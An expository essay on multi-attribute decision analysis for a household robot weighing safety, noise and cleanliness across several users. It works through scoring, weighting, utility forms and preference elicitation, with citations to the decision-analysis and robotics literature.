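# How a robot can choose among actions that affect several users: multi-attribute decision analysis

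## What decision does the robot face, and what does a multi-attribute model do for it?

Multi-attribute decision analysis is a method for choosing among actions whose outcomes differ in several respects, such as safety, noise and speed. The analyst lists the attributes that matter, scores each action on each attribute, decides how much each attribute counts, and combines the scores into a ranking. Statisticians and operations researchers developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s to help people make hard choices. A robot that works among several people faces the same kind of choice, with the added complication that its actions affect people who want different things.

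Suppose a household robot finds spilled water in a hallway. Ana is unsteady and might slip. Ben is on a work call in the next room. Chloe is expecting guests and wants the hall clean before they arrive. The robot can vacuum up the water now, which is fast and thorough but loud. It can mop, which is quiet but slower and leaves the floor less clean. Or it can put up a warning sign and wait for Ben's call to end.

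*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026), a set of household scenes for testing robot planners, opens with a similar hallway, where there is water on the floor and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot can clean up or try to comfort her, and there is a decent reason for either. The decision in the hallway with Ana, Ben and Chloe has all five features that Keeney (1982), in *Decision Analysis*, treats as fundamental to complex decisions: somebody has objectives to meet, only one of several possible actions can go ahead, the actions have different consequences, the consequences are uncertain, and some of them are better than others. They are uncertain here because the robot does not know how long Ben will talk or whether Ana will need to cross the hall before he finishes.

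### Why one user's wishes do not settle it

The usual way to make a robot considerate is to model its user's preferences and pick the action that scores best in that model. A robot with a perfect model of Chloe would vacuum and disrupt Ben's call, while one with a perfect model of Ben would keep quiet and leave the hall half-cleaned for Chloe's guests. More data about either of them would not help, because the robot needs a judgement about how Ben's loss compares in size with Chloe's gain, and neither model contains it.

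Telling a robot to obey its users doesn't settle what it should do either. In *MAP*, a language-model-based planning system for several users, Lee, Choi and Mutlu (2025) describe a family in which one person asks the robot to leave the kitchen counter alone because the caulk is fresh. Another, unaware of the caulk, asks it to put the groceries there. "Do what the user says" could mean obeying the latest request, the earliest one, the owner of the house, or whoever knew about the caulk. Civit, Stower and colleagues, in *Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts*, list nine things a robot might do when two users disagree. These include waiting for them to sort it out, picking a preference at random, siding with an expert, looking for something in between, and taking turns in proportion to some weighting. A robot trying to serve both users could do any of these.

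Instructions also leave out how far each user would compromise, which is what the robot most needs to know. Mopping partly satisfies both "clean the hall" and "keep it quiet", but the robot can't tell from these instructions how much cleanliness Chloe would give up or how much noise Ben could bear. It needs quantitative preferences to work that out.

### The steps of the analysis

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, divides decision analysis into four steps: structuring the problem, quantifying the uncertainties, quantifying the decision maker's preferences, and evaluating the alternatives. This scheme has one decision maker. For a robot with several users, it helps to divide these steps further and add an aggregation step.

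1. List the actions. What the robot can physically do is a matter of fact. But an action that nobody lists can never win, and "ask Ben to take the call upstairs" may well be better than any of the three above.
2. Choose the attributes. An attribute is a measurable respect in which outcomes differ and which someone cares about; fall risk, noise and cleanliness are obvious candidates. This is a value judgement. If the designer leaves noise off the list, Ben has lost before the scoring starts.
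3. Predict the outcomes. How loud is the vacuum through Ben's door? How long does the floor stay wet after mopping, and how likely is Ana to slip on it? These are factual questions, and the answers are usually probabilities.
4. Elicit each user's values. Elicitation means finding out, by questions, choices or observation, how good each outcome is for a user and how much each attribute counts for that user. The values are the user's own. Whether the robot has recorded them correctly is a question of fact.
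5. Aggregate. An aggregation rule is a formula that turns the users' separate scores into one ranking of actions. Someone has to choose the rule and the person weights, meaning how much each user's score counts, and this is a value judgement. The rest is arithmetic.
6. Test sensitivity. The robot varies the doubtful inputs and checks whether a different action comes out on top. The calculation is mechanical, though it takes some judgement to say which inputs are doubtful and by how much.
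7. Act, or ask. If the ranking hangs on a number that the robot is unsure of, it may do better to check with someone first. How close the scores must be to justify interrupting Ben is again a value judgement.

Keeping the factual steps separate from the others is useful because disagreements about them call for different remedies. If Ben thinks a mopped floor is safe for Ana and Chloe doubts it, someone can measure how slippery the floor is. Measurement won't help if they disagree because Chloe thinks her guests matter more than Ben's call. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (Phillips, 2025), which draws on more than fifty years of work with organisations, has the analyst ask what expertise the judgements need and what potentially different expertise the value trade-offs need. A physiotherapist may be the best judge of Ana's chance of falling, but that gives the physiotherapist no special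 standing to decide how much risk a quiet half hour is worth.

Sensitivity testing can show that some disagreements don't affect which option ranks first. Phillips describes a British manufacturer whose board had spent eleven months rejecting a safer design for its best-selling product, even though the old design had nearly killed a user. Phillips built a model of the choice with the managers, and board members disputed several of its probabilities and sums of money. When the analysts varied the figures, the old product came out ahead only if three changes were made together, and no member believed all three. The board approved the new design at that meeting. Similarly, if mopping ranks first whether Ben's call is trivial or vital, the robot can mop without knowing which it is. But unlike the board, which had months and a facilitator, the robot may have only a minute, so the household and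 the designers have to do most of the work of choosing attributes, values and the aggregation rule before a spill happens.

In his 1975 survey, Keeney called quantifying preferences the weakest link of the four steps. Simulation models often produced probabilities for each outcome, which the decision maker then had to combine informally with preferences. Keeney makes the same complaint in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* about environmental decisions, where people usually weigh advantages against disadvantages informally. A human official can work that way, but a robot can't really, because the software that selects its actions already contains some way of weighing, even if nobody intended it. In one test scenario by Lee and colleagues, a robot in a care facility settles conflicting requests in alphabetical order of the residents' names. This is also an aggregation rule, and it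 favors residents whose names come early in the alphabet. A multi-attribute model replaces such a rule with stated scores and weights, which the people affected can read and dispute.

### Users, bystanders and the spread of effects

A user is a person whom the robot serves and whom its action affects. A bystander is a person whom the action affects but whom the robot does not serve. Ana, Ben and Chloe are users, and Chloe's guests and the colleague on Ben's call are bystanders.

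Existing systems differ in whether they take bystanders' interests into account. *COMMET* (2025) handles human interference with a household robot's tasks, including cases in which another person occupies the space the robot needs or tries to give it orders. A language model receives five earlier examples of the user's choices and picks the option that best fits that user's preferences. An urgency rating indicates when the robot may compromise. Only the user's preferences determine what counts as a good solution, even though the other person is part of the problem. Han and colleagues instead have language models write a reaction for each scene from everyone the robot's decision affects, and they derive the values at stake from those reactions.

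The designer can protect bystanders in the hallway with a fixed limit, such as never leaving a wet floor unmarked, or give them scores of their own. Separate scores risk double counting. Chloe wants a clean hall for the guests' sake, so if the guests also get a score for cleanliness, the same clean floor counts twice. A score for the guests' risk of slipping would avoid this problem, because Chloe's wish for a clean hall does not cover that risk.

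Some people who are neither users nor bystanders have opinions about what the robot should do. Civit and colleagues imagine a robot that serves food and drink at home. A nutritionist has told it that the user should eat less sugar, and the user asks for a soda. They treat this as a conflict between two preferences. But the soda affects only the person who drinks it, and the nutritionist's knowledge is mostly about how sugar affects that person's health, so it belongs with the predictions. The drinker should decide how much health is worth giving up for a soda, at least if the drinker is a competent adult.

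Effects also differ in whether they reach everyone nearby or only one person. Noise is a shared effect because the vacuum produces one level of it for everyone nearby. Room temperature is also shared, and Lee and colleagues mention a conflict between one user's ceiling of 70 degrees and another's preference for 80. Help is person-specific, so if Ana wants a steadying arm just as Chloe asks for the mop, one of them has to wait. Similarly, if all the residents of a care home want their wake-up call at seven, some have to wait.

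For a shared effect, the robot makes one prediction and scores it once for each user, since the same hum may not matter to Chloe but may matter a great deal to Ben. For a person-specific effect, it needs a separate prediction for each user, and the description of the action must include the order of service, so "help Ana, then mop" and "mop, then help Ana" are different actions. Fall risk is a mixed case because everyone shares the wet floor, but Ana faces most of the danger.

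### One person, a vote, a negotiation

A single person with several goals can use almost the same model. In 1957, Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls that he and his wife scored the options on ten objectives and that Harvard won easily. When one person trades quiet against cleanliness, that person experiences both the loss and the gain, and can say which is larger. Nobody in the hallway experiences both the effect on Ben's call and the effect on Chloe's floor. Weighing one user's gain against another's loss requires an interpersonal comparison, which the single-person model does not include.

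A vote avoids the comparison by ignoring how much people care. If Ana and Chloe both put the vacuum first, Ben is outvoted two to one, whether the noise would irritate him slightly or make him lose a client. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy five conditions that each look reasonable. Keeney (1975), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, showed that closely analogous conditions can all be satisfied at once if the rule uses numerical scores, which reflect how strongly each person prefers an option. The comparisons between people then have to be explicit.

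The robot's decision also differs from bargaining, because one robot makes the choice and the users supply information. If each of the three residents had a robot, the robots would have to reach a deal, and its terms would depend on what each could do without the others. Raiffa treats individual decisions, games and negotiations as separate fields, but wishes the boundaries were more porous. The hallway example shows why one might, since Ben could exaggerate how much the noise bothers him to influence the robot's choice.

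Someone must also choose the aggregation rule. Keeney distinguishes a "benevolent dictator", who imposes the rule from outside, from a "participatory group", whose members must agree on it themselves. A manufacturer that ships the robot with fixed person weights acts as a benevolent dictator, while a household that settles the weights together is a participatory group. Keeney warns that such a group may not reach a consensus, in which case it cannot use the model as intended.

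### Where the method comes from

The method began as advice for human decision makers. Raiffa spent the summer of 1964 at RAND, an American research organisation, reviewing the methods behind its reports. He often found that analysts had paid too little attention to competing objectives and so had optimised the wrong quantity. He wrote a report on decisions with multiple objectives, and with his doctoral student Ralph Keeney he developed its ideas into a general theory. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) is the manuscript of their book, which they circulated at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, an East–West research centre in Austria whose first director was Raiffa. The book appeared in 1976 as *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Early work also covered group decisions. *Group Decision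 Making Using Cardinal Social Welfare Functions* (Keeney and Kirkwood, 1975) studied group scores calculated from the members' own utility functions, and proved that under certain reasonable conditions the formula can take only a few special forms.

Robotics came to the problem much later, through work on adapting a robot to its user. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and finds that most of it deals with a single user. Where caregivers' views matter, designers typically build them into the robot in advance, often after design sessions with the people concerned. The paper's own test case is a robot that assesses frailty in older adults while a caregiver and a care recipient want different things from it. The paper's method resolves the conflict by weighing arguments instead of adding up scores. There were a few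 earlier attempts to handle several users, but the 2024 workshop paper by Civit, Stower and colleagues still described users with competing preferences as a case that had "yet to be explored". A designer who wants scores for Ana, Ben and Chloe will therefore find most of the mathematics in management science, and most of the techniques for learning preferences in studies of robots with a single user.

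## How are the actions scored for one user?

Scoring the three hallway actions for one user starts with the list of attributes, and mistakes in that list are hard to repair later.

### From broad aims to measures

People usually state their aims too vaguely for a robot to predict anything about them. For example, Chloe wants the hall to look nice, and Ana wants to feel safe. Analysts turn such aims into measures by drawing a value tree, with the overall aim at the top and more specific aims branching off below. In *Multiple Objective Decision Making*, Wall and MacKenzie (2015) suggest working both down and up the tree. Working down, the analyst keeps asking "What do you mean by that?" until the answer is something measurable. Working up, the analyst starts from a wish list and asks of each item "Why is that there?", which sorts the items under broader aims and exposes duplicates. Most people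 find it hard to start from generalities, but a long wish list usually contains duplicates and is more likely to miss something important, because nobody can check a long list properly.

For the spill, the top of the tree might be "handle the spill well". The residents explain that this means nobody falls, Ben's call isn't disturbed by noise, and the hall is fit for guests. Another round of questions turns these into the chance that anyone slips this afternoon, the noise level at Ben's desk during his call, and the state of the floor when the guests arrive. The robot can predict all three for each action, so the questioning can stop.

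Adding speed as a fourth attribute would count the same concerns twice. Speed matters here because Ana might slip while the floor is wet and Chloe's guests are on their way, and the tree already covers both reasons. In *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, the British Government Analysis Function (2024) advises analysts to list what people need and leave out the ways of achieving it. In its example, a training centre that wants more capacity shouldn't list the number of trainers under that aim, because hiring trainers is only one way to achieve it.

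Wall and MacKenzie want a finished tree in which each objective appears once, nothing important is missing, and every measure is usable. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, add that each attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. It can be hard to meet all five criteria. The chance of a slip is a direct measure, but the robot may have little data on it. The number of minutes until the floor dries is easy to predict, but it is a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Wall and MacKenzie prefer natural measures such as decibels. For objectives with no natural unit, such as cleanliness, they construct a scale with described levels, such as "no marks", "streaks" and "puddles". Robot designers will be tempted to use proxies because sensors supply them easily, but a robot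 that minimises drying time might leave the front door open in winter and make the house cold.

### Scores, weights and the sum

Decibels and streaks can't be added together, so the analyst converts each measure to a scale from 0 to 1. Wall and MacKenzie illustrate this with a fictitious army buying a radar. The buyer rates each extra 100 km of range out of ten, giving 10, 10, 8, 7, 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. The ratings total 44.65, so a range of 300 km scores 28/44.65, or about 0.63, while the last 300 km together add less than 0.02. For something people want less of, such as noise, the analyst starts the questions at the worst level and works down.

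Differences between these scores represent strength of preference. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives the example of a thirsty person on a hot day who slightly prefers iced tea to iced coffee but strongly prefers either to no iced drink. The two drinks should get similar scores, and going without should get a much lower one. Morton admits that nobody can observe strength of preference directly. An onlooker can see which drink the person takes, but not how strongly the person prefers it.

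The hallway actions get these scores:

| Action | Safety | Quiet | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mop | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Put up a sign and wait | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On each attribute, the worst of the three actions scores 0 and the best scores 1. The mop's 0.8 for quiet means that switching from the vacuum to the mop brings four fifths of the relief that silence would. To keep the example simple, all three residents share these scores and differ only in their weights. Real residents would also score the actions differently. Ben, for example, might find any sound his client can hear almost as bad as the vacuum.

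The simplest way to combine the scores is to multiply each by its weight and add:

v(a) = Σ w_j v_j(x_j)

Here x_j is the level of attribute j that action a produces, v_j is the 0-to-1 score of that level, and w_j is the user's weight for the attribute. Each user's weights sum to 1. How a robot could learn the weights is a separate problem. For Ben and the mop, the weighted sum is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.73.

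| User | Weight: safety | Weight: quiet | Weight: cleanliness | Value: vacuum | Value: mop | Value: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Chloe | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

Ana and Chloe both prefer the vacuum, and Ben narrowly prefers the mop. If Ben's weight for quiet rose from 0.70 to 0.74 and his other weights shrank in proportion, he would prefer that the robot wait. Each user's scores are on a separate scale, so Ana's 0.90 and Chloe's 0.80 for the vacuum do not mean that it would please Ana more.

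Ben's weights of 0.2 for safety and 0.7 for quiet measure how much a move from the worst level to the best level of each counts for him. The worst level of safety in this example is a puddle with a warning sign beside it, so his low weight for safety need not be callous. If leaving the puddle unmarked were also an option, the move would be bigger and the weight should be too. The Government Analysis Function calls a scale "local" when the options set its limits, and "global" when the analyst sets the range independently of them. A robot that reuses Ben's weights from one spill to the next needs a global scale, because on a local scale the meaning of 0.2 would change with the options.

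### When a sum gets someone's preferences wrong

A weighted sum can represent a user's preferences only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. This means that the user's preferences among the levels of any group of attributes don't depend on the fixed levels of the other attributes.

Chloe's preferences could easily violate this condition. Suppose she prefers a noisy robot and a spotless hall to a quiet robot and a streaky hall when the floor is dry enough to walk on. If the floor will be too wet to cross all evening, she will bring her guests in through the kitchen, so she would prefer the quiet robot and the streaky hall. A weighted sum can't reproduce both preferences, whatever the scores and weights. It ranks noisy-and-spotless above quiet-and-streaky when the weighted gain in cleanliness exceeds the weighted loss of quiet. The safety term is the same for both options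 and cancels out, so the ranking can't depend on how wet the floor is.

This is easy to miss when checking the attributes one at a time, because Chloe never wants more noise or more dirt for its own sake. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, call this weaker property weak separability and point out that it does not guarantee that the attribute scores can be added. Even the weaker property can fail, as it does for a diner in Greco (2018), *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Ordinal Regression and Robust Ordinal Regression*, who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. A robot planning this person's dinner can't give red wine a fixed number of points, but it could score how well the wine suits the food, which is what the diner cares about. A failure of independence is often a sign that the value tree contains the wrong attributes.

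Some failures are harder to repair. Morton describes a house buyer who would use extra space for parties, but only if the house is cheap enough to leave money for entertaining. In an expensive house, the extra space would just mean more cleaning. Price and space both belong in the tree, but the value of extra space depends on the price.

Abdellaoui and Gonzales show that, with at least three attributes, independence is nearly enough for a sum of attribute scores to represent the user's preferences. The user must also be able to rank all outcomes consistently, and some technical conditions must hold: every attribute must matter, none may matter infinitely more than another, and the levels must be adjustable finely enough to produce exact ties. The scores are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

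With only two attributes, an additive score also requires the Thomsen condition. Under this condition, a user who is indifferent between (x₁, z₂) and (z₁, y₂), and also between (z₁, x₂) and (y₁, z₂), must be indifferent between (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂). An additive score turns each of the first two indifferences into an equation between two sums. Adding the equations cancels the z terms and leaves the third indifference.

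These theorems don't quite fit a robot's situation. They cover every conceivable combination of levels, including a silent action that cleans as well as the vacuum, but the robot has only three actions and may never face an exact tie. A designer can use the theorems mainly as a list of things to check. For example, the designer could ask Chloe to choose between noisy-and-spotless and quiet-and-streaky twice, once with a dry floor and once with an impassable one, to see whether her choice changes.

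People do sometimes pass such checks. Keeney reports a study of budget choices in a small school district, where the attributes were pupils' results in four subjects. The analyst questioned nine administrators and school committee members and confirmed that their trade-offs between any two subjects did not depend on results in the other two. But it is less obvious how test results in science and mathematics could interact than how a wet floor and a party could.

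### When an action may fail

So far the robot has known what each action will do. Suppose instead that the vacuum sometimes clogs, after making all its noise and removing none of the water. This outcome scores 0 on every attribute. If the vacuum clogs one time in five and there is no time to try anything else, the robot might simply weight Chloe's values by their probabilities: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.64. This is still better than the 0.59 she gets from the mop. On this reckoning, the mop becomes the better choice for Chloe once the chance of clogging passes about 26%, and for Ana once it passes a third.

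Chloe's values describe how strongly she prefers one guaranteed outcome to another, so she could have these values and still hate taking chances. Keeney warns that a value function isn't necessarily appropriate for decisions under uncertainty, although it helps a great deal in building a function that is.

The robot needs a utility function, a score whose expected value ranks uncertain actions correctly. Abdellaoui and Gonzales describe how to construct one. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the user is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The utility of an uncertain action is Σ p_i u(x_i), the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar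 Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions must rank them this way.

Suppose Chloe's utility is the square root of her value. Her ranking of outcomes that are certain stays the same. The mop now has a utility of 0.77 and a successful vacuuming 0.89. With a one-in-five chance of clogging, the vacuum's expected utility is 0.8 × 0.89, or about 0.72, so she prefers the mop. She now switches to the mop at a 14% chance of clogging instead of 26%. Danielson (2023), in *Foundations of Computational Decision Analysis*, calls such a person risk-averse, because she prefers actions whose outcomes vary less.

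Safety is measured by the probability of a fall, so an even chance of a 2% or a 4% risk is the same as a 3% risk. Expected utility therefore requires the safety score to fall in a straight line as the risk rises, if noise and dirt stay the same. The mop's score of 0.6 means that mopping removes 60% of the extra fall risk that waiting carries compared with vacuuming. But Ana, like many people, might care much more about reducing the risk from 1% to zero than from 3% to 2%, and that preference would conflict with the theory.

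Questions about gambles are also difficult to use in practice. Morton notes that they require skill with probability that many people lack, and that many find them confusing and irrelevant. A value function is enough when outcomes are nearly certain, as when a robot chooses which cup to bring, but it is harder to justify when an action could lead to a serious injury such as a broken hip.

### Multiplying instead of adding

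A utility function doesn't have to be a sum either. Ben might have to choose between two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings quiet and a clean hall, and tails brings noise and a dirty hall. In the second, heads brings quiet and a dirty hall, and tails brings noise and a clean hall. Both tosses give him an even chance of quiet and an even chance of a clean hall, so any sum gives them the same expected utility. But Ben may well prefer the second, because it guarantees him either quiet or a clean hall. Abdellaoui and Gonzales call attributes additively independent when the user is indifferent between all such pairs of gambles. If Ben isn't indifferent, his utility function needs a formula other than a sum.

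The usual next step is the multiplicative form:

1 + KU = Π(1 + K k_j u_j)

The symbol Π means that the brackets for all the attributes are multiplied together. Each u_j is a 0-to-1 utility for one attribute, and k_j is the utility of having that attribute at its best and everything else at its worst. K is a single constant for how the attributes interact. With two attributes, the formula multiplies out to

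U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + K k₁k₂u₁u₂

The last term adds a bonus or penalty when both attributes are good. If K is positive, the attributes are complements, and each is worth more when the other is good. If K is negative, they are substitutes, and one partly makes up for the lack of the other. Ben's preference for the second coin toss implies a negative K.

The k_j determine K. When every attribute is at its best, U and all the u_j equal 1, so K must satisfy 1 + K = Π(1 + K k_j). If the k_j sum to more than 1, K lies between −1 and 0. If they sum to less than 1, K is positive. If they sum to exactly 1, K is zero and the formula becomes the ordinary weighted sum, as it does with the hallway weights.

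Suppose Chloe decides that her guests need everything to be right, and that one good attribute on its own is worth only half of what her weights imply. Her constants are then 0.15 for safety, 0.10 for quiet and 0.25 for cleanliness. They sum to 0.5, and solving the equation gives K ≈ 5.16. The vacuum now scores 0.59, the mop 0.47 and waiting 0.10. The vacuum still scores highest, but its lead over the mop shrinks from 0.21 to 0.13 because its noise now reduces the benefit of a dry, clean floor.

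Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment with an even simpler product, quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the length of life by a factor for its quality. Morton explains that a weighted sum would make no sense, because it would give points for excellent health during a life extension of zero length.

Keeney gives a theorem for when the multiplicative form is justified with three or more attributes. It sets two conditions on one chosen attribute, say safety. First, the user's trade-offs between safety and each of the other attributes must not depend on the levels of the rest. Second, the user's preferences among gambles on safety alone must not depend on how noisy or dirty the hallway is, a condition called utility independence. If both hold, the utility function must be either additive or multiplicative. For the hallway, this means three checks per user: safety against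 quiet, safety against cleanliness, and gambles on safety. For the last check, Abdellaoui and Gonzales suggest finding the guaranteed level of safety that the user considers as good as a given gamble, and repeating this with another attribute at three different levels. If the answers roughly agree, safety passes this check.

The multiplicative form doesn't help with Chloe's kitchen door, though, because it has only one constant for all interactions and still implies that her trade-off between quiet and cleanliness is the same whether or not the hall is passable. She needs the multilinear form, which has a separate constant for each pair of attributes and another for all three together. In an early use that Keeney describes, twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel, and the analysts fitted eight constants for each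 pilot. They compared the pilots' choices in forty pairs of situations with the choices that the formulas implied, and found the match satisfactory. But the number of constants roughly doubles with every added attribute, and for four or more attributes Keeney considers only the additive and multiplicative forms practical. He adds that they may be good approximations even when their conditions don't hold exactly.

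### Concern for the other users

Ben is steady on his feet, so when he gives safety a weight of 0.2 he is presumably thinking mostly of Ana. Should his concern for her count in his own score? If the robot removes his safety term, his values become 0.10 for the vacuum, 0.61 for the mop and 0.70 for waiting, so his favourite changes from the mop to waiting.

Ben's concern about Ana's fall risk is a real preference, so a score without it would describe someone more selfish than he is. But including it leads to double counting, as with the clean floor and Chloe's guests. A combined score would count Ana's fall risk three times, through her own weight of 0.7, Ben's 0.2, and Chloe's 0.3. Applying Wall and MacKenzie's rule that each objective should appear once would reveal duplicates within a single value tree, but these are spread across three trees, none of which repeats an objective.

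The robot would therefore protect a well-loved grandmother more carefully than a lodger whom nobody knows, even if both were equally likely to fall. Ben's concern for Ana's safety also leaves less weight for his own call, because his weights sum to 1. A housemate who cared only about himself would put all his weight on his own comfort.

Ben might care about Ana's fall risk for two reasons. If she falls, he may spend the evening in a hospital waiting room, and that effect on him belongs in his score. He may also want her to be well for her own sake, but her score already covers her wellbeing. A robot could ask Ben for his weights twice, once considering only what happens to him and once considering everybody, and use the first set when it combines scores. I expect people to find the first question odd, or even a little insulting, and some won't be able to answer it. The hallway weights include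 concern for others, so any total based on them gives Ana's fall risk some extra influence.

### Should the robot's responsibility count?

All of these scores depend only on outcomes. In *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022) propose scoring whole sequences of events instead, so that the robot's part in causing a danger can count against it. They imagine a childminding robot near a lake. If a rescued child has a utility of 0.5 and a child in the water has a utility of −0.2, a robot scored only on outcomes can gain by pushing a child in and pulling the child out again.

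Yun and colleagues try three formulas. The simplest averages the utilities of all the states in the sequence. Rescuing a child found in the water scores 0.15, but so does rescuing the child, pushing it back in and rescuing it again, so the robot has no reason to stop after the first rescue. The second formula averages only the bad states, leaving out the initial one. The single rescue then scores 0 and the repeated one −0.1. The third, a variant of the second that discounts repetitions, gives 0 and −0.05. None of the three has all the properties they wanted. For example, none makes losses grow as bad events accumulate.

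A worse problem with the blame formulas is that they give no credit for helping. They do penalize walking away from the child, but a sequence that consists only of the child being in the water scores 0, the same as a rescue.

Much of the lake problem may come from a bad choice of attribute. In the paper's story, leaving a dry child alone is worth 0 and rescuing a wet one is worth a lot. But rescue is a means to the child's safety, so it doesn't belong in the value tree, just as the number of trainers at the training centre doesn't. If the robot scored safety instead, a child who never went near the water would score at least as high as one just rescued from it, and the robot would gain nothing by pushing a child in.

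Responsibility can still affect the score. Ana could slip on water that Chloe spilled, or on water that the robot spread with its mop. If the chances are equal, a score based on outcomes rates these as equally bad, but Ana may mind more about an injury that the robot causes. If she does, then whether the robot caused the injury is one of her attributes, and she can give it a weight. If only the manufacturer minds, it doesn't belong in her score.

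Rewarding the robot for avoiding blame could also backfire. Suppose the designer adds a "blamelessness" attribute to Ben's score, with 1 for waiting, which leaves the water as the robot found it, and 0 for mopping or vacuuming. A weight of just 3% is enough to make waiting his top-ranked action, and waiting is the worst of the three for Ana. Yun and colleagues leave uncertainty to future work, so their formulas do not yet cover how much blame a robot should bear for creating a risk that led to no harm.

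## How can the robot find out what each user wants?

Ana does not know that her weight for safety is 0.7, and few people could name such a number unprompted, so the robot has to infer it from questions she can answer or from what she does. Decision analysts designed their questions for clients who would sit through a long interview. A robot can also learn from everyday choices, which takes less effort from the household, but it is more likely to misread them.

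### Questions about weights

In swing weighting, the user imagines that every attribute is at its worst level and decides which one to improve first. The robot might ask Ana, "Suppose the vacuum has clogged. It made all its noise, the puddle is still there and the floor is dirty. If you could put one of these right, which would it be?" She picks the puddle, so that change gets 100 points. The robot then asks how many points silence and a clean floor would each be worth on the same scale. She gives 14 for silence and 29 for a clean floor. Dividing each score by the total of 143 gives weights of 0.70 for safety, 0.10 for quiet and 0.20 for cleanliness. Aalto University's *Web-HIPRE Help*, the manual for an online decision program, describes the same first step of giving 100 points to the most important change from worst to best.

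In a trade-off question, the robot asks the user for levels instead of points. Suppose the chance that someone slips is 6% if the robot waits, 3% if it mops and 1% if it vacuums, which fits the safety scores of 0, 0.6 and 1. The robot asks Ana to imagine a noisy, dirty hall with a 6% risk. "I could get the floor spotless and leave the risk at 6%, or I could leave the floor dirty and lower the risk. How low would the risk have to be for you to find the two equally good?" If she answers 4.6%, then a clean floor is worth 1.4 of the 5 percentage points between the worst and best risk, so her weight for cleanliness is 0.28 times her weight for safety. If she answers 5.3% to the same question about silence, her weight for quiet is 0.14 times her weight for safety. The weights must sum to 1, so they are again about 0.70 for safety, 0.10 for quiet and 0.20 for cleanliness.

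Swing points are easier to give than answers to the trade-off question, but it is hard to say what Ana commits to by giving 14 points. The trade-off question describes two situations she could in principle face, although few people can tell a 4.6% risk from a 5% one.

### A weight needs a range

A weight measures how much a user values moving from the worst outcome to the best, so it has to change when the gap between those outcomes changes. Suppose the household lays a non-slip mat that halves the extra risk of waiting or mopping rather than vacuuming. The risks are now 3.5% for waiting, 2% for mopping and 1% for vacuuming. On a local scale, the safety scores are still 0, 0.6 and 1. But moving from worst to best now removes only 2.5 percentage points of risk instead of 5, so it should count for half as much. Halving Ben's safety weight and rescaling changes his weights from 0.2, 0.7 and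 0.1 to 0.11, 0.78 and 0.11. His favourite action changes from mopping to waiting, which are now worth 0.74 and 0.78 to him. If the robot asks him again how important safety is and he gives the same answer as before, it will wrongly conclude that he wants it to mop.

People do tend to give the same answer whatever the range. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments in which weights did not change with the range at all when participants rated importance directly. Swing and trade-off weights did change, but less than the theory requires. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also reports too little adjustment with both methods tested, though the bias was smaller when the weights came from a regression than when people stated ratios directly. The experimenters also tried weights based on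 the typical range that people may have in mind when they answer, and found them no better.

The robot should therefore name both ends of the range whenever it asks. The question most people would think of first, "How important is safety to you?", is a bad one because it names neither. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a British government guide, calls swing weighting "the critical element" of the method because it takes account of the gap between the best and worst options. On a global scale, such as 1% to 6% for every spill, the mat changes the scores of the actions but not the weights, so nobody has to make a mental adjustment.

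The shape of the value tree also affects the answers. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, people start by dividing the weight equally among the branches and then adjust too little. So if a designer splits cleanliness into "streaks" and "dust", cleanliness will probably gain weight for everyone, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

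Trade-off questions have their own bias. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people about renting a flat, with rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops as the attributes. The researchers suspected that people who adjust an attribute upwards from its worst level stop too soon. If Ana stops at 5% when her real answer is 4.6%, the robot will underestimate how much she cares about a clean floor. Each person adjusted the most important attribute against the others, and the others against the least important one. Consistent answers would have given the same weights both ways, but the most important attribute got an average weight of 0.592 the first way and 0.553 the second, while the middle attribute got 0.272 and 0.331.

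Sun and colleagues recommend asking in both directions and fitting one set of weights to all the answers. This gave 0.581 and 0.299. But the combined weights were almost bound to fall between the other two sets because they used the same answers, and nobody knows the participants' true weights, so the experiment can't show whether combining the answers is more accurate. The experiment does show that the choice of reference attribute matters. For one participant, it changed the middle attribute's weight by 0.66. The experiment also suggests that these questions are demanding. Of the 404 people who finished the questionnaire, 68 gave answers that the experimenters discarded because they fell outside the allowed range or repeated one value throughout. The participants were paid volunteers fluent in English, and they spent an average of almost 17 minutes on the questionnaire, which also covered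 a second decision.

### Questions about levels and gambles

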